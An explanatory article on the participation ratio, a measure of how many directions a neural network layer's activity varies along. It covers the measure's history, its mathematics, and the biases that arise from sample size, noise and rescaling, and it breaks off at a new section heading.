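# The participation ratio as a measure of dimensionality in neural networks, and what low values say about feature use

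## What is a network's representation, and why count its dimensions?

The participation ratio (PR) is an effective count of the directions along which a neural network's activity varies. If a layer of a thousand units has a participation ratio of twenty, its activity is about as spread out as if it varied equally along twenty directions and not at all along the rest. Physicists devised the measure for vibrations in solids, neuroscientists adapted it to the activity of brain cells, and machine-learning researchers now use it to compare networks trained in different ways. Some of them read a low value as a sign that a network relies on only a few features of its input. Whether that interpretation is sound depends on what the ratio measures.

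### A layer's activity as a cloud of points

A neural network is a stack of layers, each made up of units, or artificial neurons. Given an input, such as a photograph, every unit computes one number, its activation. The activations of a layer with N units form a vector, which is a point in a space with N axes. Ten thousand photographs give a cloud of ten thousand points, and that cloud is the layer's *representation* of those photographs. The representation depends on both the network and the photographs, so the same layer produces a different cloud if all the photographs show cats.

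A network's activity is easier to picture with three neurons than with a thousand. *Lyapunov spectra of chaotic recurrent neural networks* (Engelken, Wolf and Abbott, 2020) includes a summary for children in which the activity of three neurons fixes a point in a bedroom. One neuron gives the point's position along the bed, another its position across the bed, and the third its height above the bed. As the activity changes, the point moves, and it may fill the room or keep to a small part of it, like a blanket crumpled on the floor or a hula hoop leaning against a desk. The hoop's *intrinsic dimension* is one, because one number (how far round the hoop) is enough to locate a point on it. But the hoop extends in two directions of the room, and the participation ratio counts both.

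We can find such directions from how the units' activations vary, individually and in pairs. A unit's *variance* is the average squared distance of its activation from its mean. It is zero if the unit gives the same output for every input and large if the output varies widely. The *covariance* of two units is the average, over all inputs, of the product of their signed distances from their means. It is positive if the units tend to rise and fall together and negative if one tends to rise as the other falls. The *covariance matrix* of a layer with N units is an N × N table with the variances on the diagonal and the covariances everywhere else.

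Now take a layer of two units that are almost copies of each other. Each has variance 1, and their covariance is 0.98:

$$C = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0.98 \\ 0.98 & 1 \end{pmatrix}$$

The cloud is a thin cigar along the diagonal when plotted with one unit on each axis. Its length runs along (1, 1), the direction in which both units go up together, and its width runs along (1, −1), in which one goes up while the other goes down. Multiplying C by (1, 1) gives (1.98, 1.98), which is 1.98 times the original vector. Multiplying C by (1, −1) gives (0.02, −0.02), which is 0.02 times the original. A vector that a matrix only stretches or shrinks is an *eigenvector* of the matrix, and the scaling factor is its *eigenvalue*. The eigenvectors of a covariance matrix are the *principal components* of the activity, and each eigenvalue is the variance along its component, as Hu and Sompolinsky explain in *The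 spectrum of covariance matrices of randomly connected recurrent neuronal networks* (2022).

The cigar has 99% of its variance along its length and 1% across it, so the two units vary along nearly one dimension. The participation ratio measures how nearly. Mazzucato, Fontanini and La Camera (2016), in *Stimuli Reduce the Dimensionality of Cortical Activity*, derived a formula for the participation ratio of any number of neurons with equal variances and the same correlation ρ between every pair (correlation is covariance rescaled to run from −1 to 1). For two neurons the formula is 2/(1 + ρ²), which gives 2 for uncorrelated units, 1.6 for a correlation of one half, and 1.02 for the near-copies above. The participation ratio is N for N independent neurons with equal variances and 1 for N neurons that move in lockstep.

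The covariance matrix doesn't show whether the leftover 1% matters to the network, which might depend on that small difference between the two units. It also compares units only two at a time. In the chaotic networks that Engelken and colleagues simulated, the activity had far more order than looking at neurons one or two at a time would suggest.

### Features, and why they are hard to count

From here on, a *feature* is a property of the input that a network computes and uses, whether or not a single unit or direction represents it. An image classifier might compute whether the picture contains fur, how round an outline is, or whether the background is grass. People want to know how many features a network depends on, partly because a classifier that recognises cows mainly by the grass will fail on a cow at the beach, and partly because the number roughly indicates how much there is to explain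 about the network.

"Sparse" has two meanings in this area that are easy to confuse. *Sparse feature use* means that a network relies on few features across the whole task, whereas *sparse activity* means that few units or features are active on any single input, even if the network uses many across all inputs. For example, a network that recognises a thousand species of bird by a thousand different markings, two or three per bird, has very sparse activity but does not have sparse feature use.

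The number of features a network ends up with may depend on how training changes it. Training usually starts from random weights (the strengths of the connections between units) and adjusts them until the outputs fit the task. In the *rich regime*, the hidden layers, those between input and output, change substantially, so that what they compute suits the task. In the *lazy regime*, the hidden layers stay close to their random initial state, and many tiny adjustments together produce a good fit without much changing what any one layer computes. Both kinds of training can fit the same data. A rich network may have dropped whatever the task does not need, while a lazy one still carries its original random mixture. Counting the features in each would show whether this is so.

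Nobody has a list of the features a network uses, so we can't count them directly. A researcher can test whether a layer carries information about fur by training a small classifier to detect fur from the layer's activations. But this works only for properties the researcher thought of, and even if the classifier succeeds, the network may not use the information. The properties that a deep network does use may have no name, and each may be spread across hundreds of units.

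Computing eigenvalues avoids this difficulty because it requires only a set of inputs and the activations they produce, with no labels or guesses about what to look for. A layer of a thousand units has a covariance matrix with a million entries, which a laptop can easily handle. The participation ratio is therefore an easily computed stand-in for the number people want but mostly cannot get, though the two are not guaranteed to agree.

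### From vibrating glass to neural networks

The measure began with the problem of counting how many atoms take part in a vibration. In a perfect crystal, a vibration runs through the whole solid as a wave and all the atoms take part. Glass is disordered, and its vibrations can be confined to a small region. In *Atomic vibrations in vitreous silica*, Bell and Dean (1970) computed the vibrations of silica glass from physical models of its atomic structure. They found that these were generally less spread out than the waves in a crystal, and most localized at high frequencies and near the edges of the frequency bands. Balduzzi (2026), in *Differential Functionalism*, a paper on the structure of conscious experience, traces the participation ratio of condensed-matter physics to their work.

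In that field the participation ratio is a fraction. Schober and Laird (1991), in *Localized low-frequency vibrational modes in glasses*, simulated glasses of 500 and 1,024 soft spheres and computed the ratio for every vibration. A vibration that moves all N atoms equally scores 1, and one confined to a single atom scores 1/N. Most vibrations scored around 0.58, with much lower values at both ends of the frequency range. Schober and Laird classified vibrations as localized using a cutoff of 0.25, which they admitted was arbitrary, but their broad results held for any cutoff between 0.15 and 0.35. Glass physicists still use the measure this way. *Boson peak in covalent network glasses* (2025) defines it as the fraction of particles that participate in a vibration. Anyone who calls a neural network's participation ratio "low" also has to choose a cutoff, and usually does so without checking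 whether the results hold for other cutoffs.

Abbott, Rajan and Sompolinsky (2009) applied a similar calculation to neurons in a study of chaos, *Interactions between Intrinsic and Stimulus-Evoked Activity in Recurrent Neural Networks*. To measure how much of the available space a simulated network's activity explores, they introduced N_eff, the effective number of principal components. Rajan, Abbott and Sompolinsky used the same definition in a 2010 conference paper, *Inferring Stimulus Selectivity from the Spatial Structure of Neural Network Dynamics*. N_eff uses the physicists' arithmetic with two changes. It is a count rather than a fraction, so n components that share the variance equally give n. Its shares also belong to principal components instead of atoms.

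Because of that swap, the participation ratio of a neural network does not measure how many units participate, despite its name. A layer in which a thousand units rise and fall together gets the lowest possible score, 1, because all of its activity lies along one direction, whereas in physics a vibration in which a thousand atoms move equally gets the highest possible score.

Abbott, Rajan and Sompolinsky simulated a network of 1,000 randomly connected units. When the connections are strong enough, such a network produces irregular, chaotic activity without any input, and N_eff rises with connection strength. With connections two and a half times as strong as the onset of chaos requires, N_eff was still only about 2% of the number of units, or roughly twenty. A strong rhythmic input suppressed the chaos and left the activity tracing an approximate circle, which spans two dimensions. The network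 was untrained, so a participation ratio far below the number of units can come from the connections and the input alone.

Hu and Sompolinsky, who use the name "participation ratio", later worked this out exactly for a simpler network of linear units with random connections, driven by noise. If g is the connection strength, which must stay below 1 for the network to be stable, a large network of N neurons has dimension N(1 − g²)². For a thousand neurons, raising g from 0.5 to 0.9 lowers the dimension from about 560 to about 36, even though the connections are equally random in both cases.

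Mazzucato and colleagues recorded small groups of neurons in the taste cortex of rats, both while the animals waited and just after a drop of salty, sweet, sour or bitter fluid reached the tongue. The participation ratio grew in proportion to the number of neurons in the group, but more slowly after a taste than during the wait, so a stimulus lowered the dimension. In these data, the participation ratio was close to the number of principal components needed to explain 80 to 90% of the variance. *Strong and localized recurrence controls the dimensionality of neural activity* compared different measures and found that the participation ratio tracks the number needed for 70%, so the correspondence is loose.

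The most useful of these studies for interpreting a low value is about monkeys reaching for targets. In *A theory of multineuronal dimensionality, dynamics and measurement*, Gao, Trautmann and colleagues (2017) took recordings from the motor areas of two monkeys that reached in eight directions, and averaged them over repeated reaches. The participation ratio was 7.1 for 109 neurons in one monkey and 4.6 for 42 neurons in the other. Gao and colleagues proved that the experiment itself limits how high the ratio can be, so these low values don't by themselves show that the motor cortex does something simple. A reach lasted about 600 milliseconds, and in the first monkey the pattern of activity needed about 126 milliseconds to change appreciably, so it could turn in a new direction only a few times during a reach. The angle of the reach imposes a similar limit, because similar angles produce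 similar activity. Together the two limits allow at most 10.5 dimensions in the first monkey and 8.6 in the second, however many neurons anyone records.

Compared with those ceilings, 7.1 and 4.6 are not especially low. Gao and colleagues concluded that the activity was about as complex as the task and its own smoothness allowed, and that only a value far below both the ceiling and the number of neurons would point to a constraint in the circuit. When they discarded up to two thirds of the neurons, the dimension of slices of the data barely changed. This doesn't necessarily contradict the steady growth in the rats, because the rat groups averaged about six neurons each, probably too few to come near any ceiling, and Gao and colleagues had averaged out the variation between reaches.

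By then the measure was becoming a standard definition. Balduzzi notes that neuroscientists, including Gao and Ganguli (2015) and Litwin-Kumar and colleagues (2017), simply call it the dimension of a representation. It reached machine learning at about the same time. *Chaos-guided Input Structuring for Improved Learning in Recurrent Neural Networks* (2017) used N_eff to show that stronger inputs lower the dimension of an artificial recurrent network's activity.

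The participation ratio can be high even when most of the texts share one idea. In *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) asked 15 language models for metaphors on twelve topics, 50 times per model and topic, and converted each answer into an embedding, a vector that a separate network computes from a text. Answers from the same model were most alike when the topic was time, and 80.5% of all answers about time compared it to a river. Yet time ranked first or second in diversity by both the participation ratio and a related count of directions. The embeddings for time were close together, but their small variance was spread across many directions, and the participation ratio depends on how evenly variance is divided among directions, regardless of the total.

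## How is the participation ratio calculated, and what values can it take?

The calculation starts from the eigenvalues λ₁, …, λ_N of a layer's covariance matrix, which are the variances of the activity along its N principal components. The participation ratio is the square of their sum divided by the sum of their squares:

$$\mathrm{PR} = \frac{\left(\sum_i \lambda_i\right)^2}{\sum_i \lambda_i^2}$$

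Suppose a layer of four units has eigenvalues 4, 3, 2 and 1. Their sum is 10 and the sum of their squares is 16 + 9 + 4 + 1 = 30, so the participation ratio is 100/30, or about 3.33. The ratio is below 4 because the activity varies more in some of the four directions than in others.

The formula looks less arbitrary in terms of *variance shares*. A component's share p_i is its eigenvalue divided by the sum of all the eigenvalues. Dividing the top and bottom of the formula by the squared sum gives

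$$\mathrm{PR} = \frac{1}{\sum_i p_i^2}$$

In the example, the shares are 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1. Their squares add up to 0.3, and 1/0.3 is again 3.33. The sum of squared shares is the mean share of a component, weighted by variance. If every component held 30% of the variance, there would be 3.33 of them. Del Giudice (2020), in a tutorial with examples from personality psychology, defines effective dimensionality this way, as the equivalent number of perpendicular directions with equal variance. When k components have equal variance and the rest have none, each of the k has a share of 1/k, the squares add up to 1/k, and the participation ratio is exactly k.

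We can also calculate the ratio without finding any eigenvalues. The eigenvalues of a matrix add up to its *trace*, the sum of the entries on its diagonal. The squared eigenvalues add up to the trace of the matrix multiplied by itself, which for a covariance matrix C equals the sum of the squares of all its entries. Therefore

$$\mathrm{PR} = \frac{(\operatorname{tr} C)^2}{\operatorname{tr}(C^2)} = \frac{\left(\sum_i C_{ii}\right)^2}{\sum_{i,j} C_{ij}^2}$$

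For the two near-copies with covariance 0.98, the diagonal adds up to 2 and the squared entries add up to 3.92, so the ratio is 2²/3.92, which is again 1.02. Gao and colleagues preferred the participation ratio to other counts largely because this form makes it much easier to prove things about. Its numerator and denominator are computed from simple sums of matrix entries, whereas a single eigenvalue is a complicated function of them.

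### The smallest and largest possible values

Eigenvalues of a covariance matrix are variances, so none of them is negative. Squaring their sum gives the sum of their squares plus the products of different eigenvalues, and these products are zero or positive. The numerator is therefore at least as large as the denominator, and the ratio is at least 1. It equals 1 only if all the products vanish, which happens when a single direction holds all the variance. (If the activity does not vary at all, the formula gives 0/0. Balduzzi sets the value to 0 in that case.)

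The upper limit follows from the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, which bounds the square of a sum of products:

$$\left(\sum_{i=1}^N 1 \cdot \lambda_i\right)^2 \le \left(\sum_{i=1}^N 1^2\right)\left(\sum_{i=1}^N \lambda_i^2\right) = N \sum_{i=1}^N \lambda_i^2$$

Dividing by the sum of squares shows that the ratio is at most N, the number of units, and equals N only if all the eigenvalues are equal. The same argument works if we leave out the zero eigenvalues, so the ratio never exceeds the matrix's *rank*, the number of nonzero eigenvalues. *Estimating Dimensionality of Neural Representations from Finite Samples* (2025) describes the participation ratio as a "softer" count than the rank for this reason. If we shrink one of n equal eigenvalues, the rank stays at n until that eigenvalue reaches zero and then drops to n − 1, but the participation ratio decreases smoothly from n to n − 1.

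A single large component limits the ratio far more than the number of units does. If the largest share is p, the sum of squared shares is at least p², so the ratio is at most 1/p². The ratio is also at least 1/p, because no share exceeds p and so the squared shares sum to at most p. A layer whose first component holds half the variance therefore has a ratio between 2 and 4. Even if the layer has a thousand units and the other 999 components split the remaining variance equally, the ratio is only 3.996.

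Adding variance can lower the participation ratio. A small increase in one eigenvalue raises the ratio only if that eigenvalue is below Σλ²/Σλ, which is 3 for the eigenvalues 4, 3, 2 and 1. Raising the 1 to 2 increases the ratio from 3.33 to 3.67, but raising the 4 to 5 reduces it to 3.10. So when the ratio falls during training, the network may have lost some directions, or it may have amplified one and left the others unchanged. For example, ten components of variance 1 give a ratio of 10, but if one of them grows to variance 10, the ratio drops to 3.3 even though the other nine stay the same.

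Different distributions can also have the same participation ratio. Political scientists use the same formula, with shares of votes or seats in place of shares of variance, to calculate the *effective number of parties*. It is 2.00 for the US House of Representatives elected in 2024 and 5.11 for the German parliament elected in 2025. A parliament in which one party has 55% of the seats, three have 10% each and fifteen have 1% each would have an effective number of 2.99. A parliament with two parties at 35% and one at 30% would have the same effective number, but a single party could govern alone only in the first.

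*The geometry and dimensionality of brain-wide activity* (Wang, Mai and colleagues, 2025) gives an example of two groups of neurons, one with eigenvalues 7, 7, 1 and the other with 9, 3, 3. Both have a participation ratio of 25/11, or about 2.27, but the first group's cloud of activity has two long axes and one short one, while the second's has one long axis and two shorter ones. Because the ratio doesn't distinguish these shapes, it is useful to plot the eigenvalues as well when they are available.

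### Many weak correlations

The trace form also connects the ratio to correlations between units. Suppose that N units all have variance σ² and that every pair has correlation ρ. Each of the N diagonal entries of the covariance matrix is σ², and each of the N(N − 1) other entries is ρσ². The trace is Nσ², the squared entries add up to Nσ⁴ + N(N − 1)ρ²σ⁴, and σ cancels:

$$\mathrm{PR} = \frac{N}{1 + (N-1)\rho^2}$$

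Even weak correlations can greatly lower the participation ratio. If the correlation between units is 0.1, one unit predicts only 1% of another's variance, but the formula gives a ratio of 1,000/10.99, or about 91, for a thousand units. A researcher who looked at only a few pairs might think these units were independent. The ratio stays below 1/ρ², which is 100 here, however many units we add, as Mazzucato and colleagues pointed out when they derived the formula.

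The ratio is low because one component has much more variance than any other. This component, in which all the units rise and fall together, has variance 1 + 999 × 0.1 = 100.9 (in units of σ²), while each of the other 999 has variance 0.9. The first component holds only 10% of the total variance, but that is enough to cap the ratio at about 98. The remaining 90% is divided equally among the other 999 directions, so a layer can score 91 out of a possible 1,000 even though it varies in all thousand directions.

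Real correlations differ from pair to pair, and real units differ in variance. *Strong and localized recurrence controls the dimensionality of neural activity* gives an exact formula for any covariance matrix:

$$\mathrm{PR} = \frac{N}{1 + v^2 + (N-1)(m^2 + s^2)}$$

Here m is the average covariance between units, s is the standard deviation of those covariances, and v is the standard deviation of the units' variances, each divided by the average variance. Because m and s enter in the same way, correlations that average zero but have a standard deviation of 0.1 reduce the ratio as much as a uniform correlation of 0.1. In recordings from the visual cortex of mice facing a blank grey screen, s made up more than 90% of the sum of m and s while the brain stayed in one state of activity. The low dimension came mostly from weak correlations that varied widely between pairs of neurons, with very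 little contribution from a shared tendency to rise and fall together.

Unequal variances lower the ratio even if the units are independent. With no correlations, the formula reduces to N/(1 + v²), where v is the standard deviation of the variances divided by their mean. A thousand independent units with v = 1 therefore have a ratio of 500. Mazzucato and colleagues found that the ceiling rises from 1/ρ² to Q/ρ² when neurons form Q separate clusters, with correlation ρ within each cluster and none between clusters. With a correlation of one half, the ceiling is 4 for a single cluster and 40 for ten.

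The participation ratio can also be calculated by comparing pairs of inputs instead of pairs of units. We subtract the mean activation vector from each input's activation vector, then take the dot product of every pair of centred vectors. The matrix of these dot products has the same nonzero eigenvalues as the covariance matrix, up to a common factor, and therefore the same participation ratio. If the centred vectors all have the same length, the ratio is one divided by the mean squared cosine of the angle between two of them. A ratio of 100 then means that the cosine is typically about 0.1 in size, so most pairs of inputs produce nearly perpendicular responses.

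Gao and colleagues used this input-by-input table to prove that a task limits the ratio. They compared neural activity at different moments and reach angles, then replaced groups of off-diagonal entries with their average or with zero. These changes shrink the denominator without changing the numerator, so the ratio can only rise. After they had removed everything except the smoothness of the activity, the resulting ratio was the upper limit set by the task.

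### What changes the ratio and what doesn't

Multiplying all activations by the same nonzero number does not change the participation ratio, because each principal component's share of the variance stays the same. Rotating the cloud of points does not change it either, because a rotation turns the principal components without changing the variance along them. For example, a layer might have one unit for fur, one for roundness and one for grass. If we rotate its activity so that every unit responds to a mixture of the three, the ratio stays the same, so we cannot use it to tell whether individual units have clear meanings.

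Rescaling a single unit does change the ratio, sometimes drastically. Take a thousand uncorrelated units of variance 1, which score 1,000, and multiply the activations of one unit by ten. Its variance becomes 100, and the ratio falls to about 110. This matters because a network can make such a change without any effect on its output. A common type of unit, the rectified linear unit, outputs its input if that is positive and zero otherwise. Multiplying the weights and bias going into such a unit by ten, and dividing the weights coming out of it by ten, gives a network that computes exactly the same function. The two networks use exactly the same features, yet one scores nine times as high as the other. (Language models often do have a few coordinates with far more variance than the rest.)

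Researchers can avoid this by dividing each unit's activations by their standard deviation, which amounts to using correlations instead of covariances. But then a unit that barely varies counts as much as the one that varies most, and its small fluctuations may be noise. For their monkey data, Gao and colleagues instead took the square root of each neuron's firing rate, which reduces but does not eliminate the differences between neurons with low and high rates. The ratio also depends on where in the network activity is measured. Engelken and colleagues calculated it twice for the same simulated networks, once from the total input to each unit and once from its output.

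Another choice is whether to subtract each unit's mean activation first (*centring*). Computing a covariance matrix includes this step by definition, but it is easy to forget when working directly from a table of activations. Without it, the average activation vector acts as an extra direction of variation. For example, a hundred independent units with mean 1 and variance 1 have a participation ratio of 100. Without centring, one direction (all units active together) accounts for just over half of the sum of the eigenvalues, and the ratio drops to 3.9. The error can be large for rectified linear units because their outputs are never negative, so their means are usually well above zero.

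### Variance thresholds and effective rank

The older way to count dimensions is to choose a percentage, such as 90%, and count the principal components needed to explain that much of the variance. Engelken and colleagues used the participation ratio to avoid choosing a percentage, which is an arbitrary decision. However, the ratio has its own built-in weighting. It squares each component's share of the variance, so large components count for much more than small ones.

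*Effective rank* weights them more gently. Roy and Vetterli, in *The Effective Rank*, proposed it for signal processing, where engineers wanted to reduce the rank of a matrix but found it awkward that rank comes only in whole numbers. Applied to variance shares, it is the exponential of their entropy:

$$\mathrm{erank} = \exp\left(-\sum_i p_i \ln p_i\right)$$

Like the participation ratio, the effective rank equals k when there are k equal eigenvalues. Both belong to a family of counts that raise each eigenvalue's share of the total to a power q, add up the results, and raise the sum to the power 1/(1 − q). Setting q to 0 gives the ordinary rank, letting q approach 1 gives the effective rank, and setting q to 2 gives the participation ratio. As q grows without limit, the count approaches 1/p, where p is the largest share. The count never rises as q increases, so the participation ratio is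 never larger than the effective rank.

The difference can be large when the eigenvalues have a long tail, as in a layer of 1,000 units with eigenvalues 1, 1/2, 1/3 and so on down to 1/1,000.

| Way of counting | Number of dimensions |
|---|---|
| One over the largest share | 7.5 |
| Participation ratio | 34 |
| Components needed for 70% of the variance | 106 |
| Effective rank | 180 |
| Components needed for 80% of the variance | 224 |
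| Components needed for 90% of the variance | 473 |
| Rank | 1,000 |

The top 34 components hold only 55% of the variance in this layer. The other 966 hold 45%, but each holds so little that together they contribute less than 2% of the sum of squares in the denominator. Gao and colleagues found that in several typical cases, if the number of top components kept equals the participation ratio, they account for 80 to 90% of the variance. In one of these cases, the i-th eigenvalue is proportional to e^(−i/D), so the ratio is about 2D and the top 2D components hold 86% of the variance. *Connectivity structure and dynamics of nonlinear recurrent neural networks* (2024) makes the related point that when eigenvalues decay smoothly, the ratio identifies the scale over which they decay.

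The rule of 80 to 90% therefore depends on how quickly the tail decays, and tails as slow as 1/i do occur in real data. Wang and colleagues recorded activity across the whole brains of larval zebrafish and found that the eigenvalues approximately followed a power law (a fixed power of their rank) over a tenfold range. For such data, it would be a mistake to keep only as many components as the participation ratio and assume that the rest are negligible.

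The two weightings give different results on the metaphors for time that Schaeffer and colleagues collected. Of the 617 answers that settled on a single metaphor, 85.1% compared time to a river, and the rest were scattered over other images. The exponential of the entropy gave an effective number of 1.86 images, while the squared-share formula can give at most 1/0.851², or 1.38, because it gives less weight to rare answers. Schaeffer and colleagues also warn that an effective number near two can come from two equally common images or from one dominant image with many rare ones, so they report the largest share beside it.

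Papers do not use these names consistently. *Active Electrosensing and Communication in MARL-trained Weakly Electric Fish Collectives*, a 2025 study of simulated electric fish, uses "effective rank" for one over the sum of squared shares, and so does Balduzzi. Other papers keep the entropy formula but apply it to the *singular values* of the table of activations, which are proportional to the square roots of the covariance eigenvalues. Taking square roots makes the values more even, so the count goes up. For the layer in the table above, "effective rank" could mean 34, 180 or about 790, depending on the paper.

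### The same formula on other quantities

The formula accepts any list of numbers that are zero or positive, and researchers apply it to many quantities besides the variances of activity. *Reduced rank regression for neural communication* (2025), a tutorial for neuroscientists, uses it for signals between two groups of neurons. A statistical model predicts the activity of one group from the other, and the ratio measures how many directions the predictable part occupies. The tutorial describes a model with ten directions in which the first two hold 95% of the predictable variance. If those two hold equal shares and the other eight split the rest equally, the ratio is 2.2. Each group's own activity could have a much higher dimension, because this ratio measures only the dimensions that the two groups share.

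Some researchers apply the formula to matrices that relate inputs to outputs. Balduzzi uses the squared singular values of the *Jacobian*, which lists how sensitive each output is to a small change in each input. *Prediction horizon shapes representations in predictive learning* (Ratzon and Barak, 2025) uses the ordinary participation ratio for hidden-layer activity, but leaves the singular values unsquared for a matrix of regression weights. Singular values of 2 and 1, for example, give 1.8 unsquared and 1.47 squared. The Jacobian describes how a network responds to small changes around one input, and the regression weights describe the linear relation between a task's inputs and its correct outputs, so neither result measures how many directions a layer's activity varies in.

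The formula can also be applied to a single vector. In *A Hidden Semantic Bottleneck in Conditional Embeddings of Diffusion Transformers*, Pham, Zhang and colleagues (2026) studied image generators that gradually turn noise into a picture. A vector of 1,152 coordinates specifies what kind of object to draw. They put the absolute values of the coordinates into the formula and got 17.67 for a model called REPA, which they interpreted as a sign that the model relies on less than 2% of the coordinates. This value reflects how many coordinates of one vector are large, not how many directions a cloud of points spreads along, and rotating the vector would change it.

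Pham and colleagues also tested what the coordinates do by setting some of them to zero and measuring image quality with a standard score on which lower is better. The full vector scored 7.2. Removing the eight largest coordinates ruined the images, raising the score to 524, while removing the 762 smallest raised it only to 9.2. Removing the 1,110 smallest raised it to 56. The 42 remaining coordinates, more than twice the participation ratio, were not enough to produce good images.

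## How far can an estimate from a finite sample be trusted?

Researchers compute the participation ratio from a few hundred or a few thousand of the endlessly many inputs a network can receive. If they use too few, the ratio comes out too low, partly because the number of inputs limits how many dimensions the activations can span. Two points always lie on a line and three in a plane. In general, P centred activation vectors span at most P − 1 dimensions, because they add up to zero and so the first P − 1 determine the last. In *Intention Collapse*, Vera (2026) measured the ratio in three language models from 200 test questions at a time, so no result could exceed 199, even though the models' layers have thousands of units.

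A finite sample tends to give too low a ratio even when the true ratio is well below the number of inputs. For centred vectors of equal length, the ratio is the inverse of the mean squared cosine over all pairs of inputs. In a sample, those pairs include each input paired with itself, for which the cosine is always 1. Suppose the true ratio is 50, so the squared cosine between two different inputs averages 0.02. A hundred inputs make 10,000 ordered pairs. The 9,900 pairs of different inputs add 198 to the sum of squared cosines, and the 100 self-pairs add 100. The mean is therefore 0.0298, which gives a measured ratio of 33.6 instead of 50.

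Chun, Canatar, Chung and Lee derived a general approximation in *Estimating Dimensionality of Neural Representations from Finite Samples*. For P inputs and Q units sampled from a much larger population, on average,

$$\frac{1}{\mathrm{PR}_{\text{measured}}} \approx \frac{1}{P} + \frac{1}{Q} + \frac{1}{\mathrm{PR}_{\text{true}}}$$

The term 1/Q arises in the same way as 1/P, from units paired with themselves. It matters for brain recordings, which capture only some of the neurons in a region. Wang and colleagues give the value that the ratio approaches as the number of neurons grows: the squared average variance divided by the average squared covariance between different neurons. In an artificial network we can record every unit in a layer, so the 1/Q term drops out. The approximation then gives these estimates for two layers with true ratios of 50 and 500:

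| Number of inputs | Estimate if the true ratio is 50 | Estimate if the true ratio is 500 | Larger estimate divided by smaller |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 33 | 83 | 2.5 |
| 1,000 | 48 | 333 | 7.0 |
| 10,000 | 49.8 | 476 | 9.6 |

With a hundred inputs, a tenfold difference between the layers looks like a 2.5-fold difference. To get within 10% of the true value, we need about nine times as many inputs as there are true dimensions, but the number of dimensions is what we are trying to estimate.

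The approximation assumes that P, Q and the true ratio are all large, and that all inputs produce activation vectors of about the same length (and likewise for the units). If the lengths vary, the bias is worse. Chun and colleagues show that P must then be multiplied by the effective fraction of inputs that produce a large response. For example, if a tenth of the inputs produce vectors with ten times the squared length of the rest, this fraction is about 0.33, so a hundred inputs give an estimate as biased as one from 33 inputs whose vectors have equal length.

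### Correcting the estimate

We could solve the approximation for the true ratio, but the result is unreliable when the sample is small. With a hundred inputs, a measured ratio of 80 implies a true ratio of 400, and a measured ratio of 85 implies 567. *Strong and localized recurrence controls the dimensionality of neural activity* uses a related method for brain recordings, extrapolating from the recorded neurons to a larger population. The extrapolated ratio does not depend systematically on the number of recorded neurons. The method does not work for counts based on a percentage of variance, because nobody has a formula for how those counts depend on the number of neurons.

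Chun and colleagues instead remove the bias at its source, by leaving out the self-pairs. Their method has three steps:

1. Write the numerator and the denominator of the participation ratio as averages of products of four activations. In the denominator, for instance, each product involves two inputs and two units.
2. Average only over products in which all the inputs are different and all the units are different. In the example above, this leaves the 9,900 pairs of different inputs, whose mean squared cosine is 0.02.
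3. Divide the new numerator by the new denominator. In the example, this gives 50.

Centring complicates the second step. The mean we subtract from each activation vector includes that vector, so subtracting it brings back products of an input with itself. The corrected formulas instead centre the data internally, using products of up to four different inputs, so they need at least four inputs. The software's PyPI page, *Sample-size invariant measure of dimensionality*, warns users to supply raw activations because centring them beforehand breaks the correction. If every unit is available, as in an artificial network, correcting for the finite sample of inputs is enough.

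The corrected numerator and denominator are each right on average, but their ratio is still slightly biased. Suppose the numerator is 1 and the true denominator is 0.02, but the estimated denominator is equally likely to be 0.018 or 0.022. The two possible ratios are 55.6 and 45.5, which average 50.5 instead of the true 50. This leftover bias is usually small, and for a given number of inputs it grows roughly in proportion to the true ratio, whereas the bias the correction removes grows roughly with the square of that ratio. However, the corrected estimate varies more from sample to sample than the uncorrected one.

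Chun and colleagues first tested the method on artificial data with a true dimension of 50. They varied the number of inputs with the number of units fixed at 100, then varied the number of units with the number of inputs fixed at 200. At 200 inputs and 100 units, the approximation predicts an uncorrected estimate of about 29. The corrected estimate stayed close to 50 over wide ranges of both numbers and was slightly off only when one of them was very small. The data also included noise, but its variance was only 0.4% of the signal's, so the test mainly checked the correction for sample size.

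Chun and colleagues then tested the correction on four sets of recordings of responses to natural images: one from the visual cortex of mice, two from different visual areas of macaques, and one from human brain scans. Nobody knows the true dimension of these data, so they discarded random parts of each dataset and checked whether the estimate changed. The uncorrected estimate depended on both the number of images and the number of recorded units, while the corrected one stayed nearly constant. Together with the results on artificial data, this is good evidence that the correction works, although a constant estimate can still be wrong.

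The last test used Llama 3, a language model. Up to 483 sentences in each of nine languages, from English to Kazakh, were run through the model, and the activity of all 4,096 units in a layer was recorded at each sentence's last token (a word or piece of a word). Correcting for the number of units made almost no difference, as expected, and correcting for the number of sentences alone worked as well as correcting for both.

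With only a tenth of the sentences, about 48 per language, the uncorrected estimate was far too low in every layer, but it still rose towards the middle of the network and then fell. The corrected estimate also showed smaller differences between layers that did not show up in the uncorrected one. With 48 sentences, true ratios of 50 and 100 would give uncorrected estimates of about 24 and 32, so even a twofold difference between layers is easy to miss.

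### Noise pushes the estimate up

Independent noise in each neuron adds a little variance in every direction, which raises the participation ratio. Suppose the activity of 1,000 neurons varies along ten directions, with variance 10 in each, and every neuron also has noise of variance 0.1. Summed over all the neurons, the noise has as much variance as the signal, and the ratio rises from 10 to 39.

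If we can record the responses to the same inputs twice, we can remove this bias. Whenever the formula multiplies two activations of the same neuron, we take one from each recording. If a neuron's true response is s and its noise is n₁ in the first recording and n₂ in the second, the product is (s + n₁)(s + n₂). The average of this product is s², because the noise is zero on average and independent between recordings. Squaring a single noisy response would give, on average, s² plus the noise variance. Some bias remains if the recordings share noise, for example because the neurons' overall responsiveness drifts slowly. Chun and colleagues suggest using more than two recordings to reduce this error.

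A trained network usually produces the same activations every time it receives the same input, so it has no noise of this kind, but the analysis can still introduce some. In *Through the Looking Glass* (2026), Oskin trained eight copies of a small language model that differed only in their random starting weights and the order of the training data. He averaged a layer's activation vector for each token over many contexts, then computed the participation ratio of these averages. Because the number of contexts was limited, each average contained some noise, spread roughly evenly over the layer's 768 directions. The variance behind this noise differed by a factor of 700 between copies, so it could have distorted the comparison between them.

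Oskin split the contexts into two halves and used them like two recordings of the same inputs. Each copy's ratio changed by less than one, while the ratios ranged from about 30 to 107, so noise was not a problem here. But splitting the contexts doesn't add tokens, so it cannot correct the downward bias from having too few.

### The ratio depends on scale

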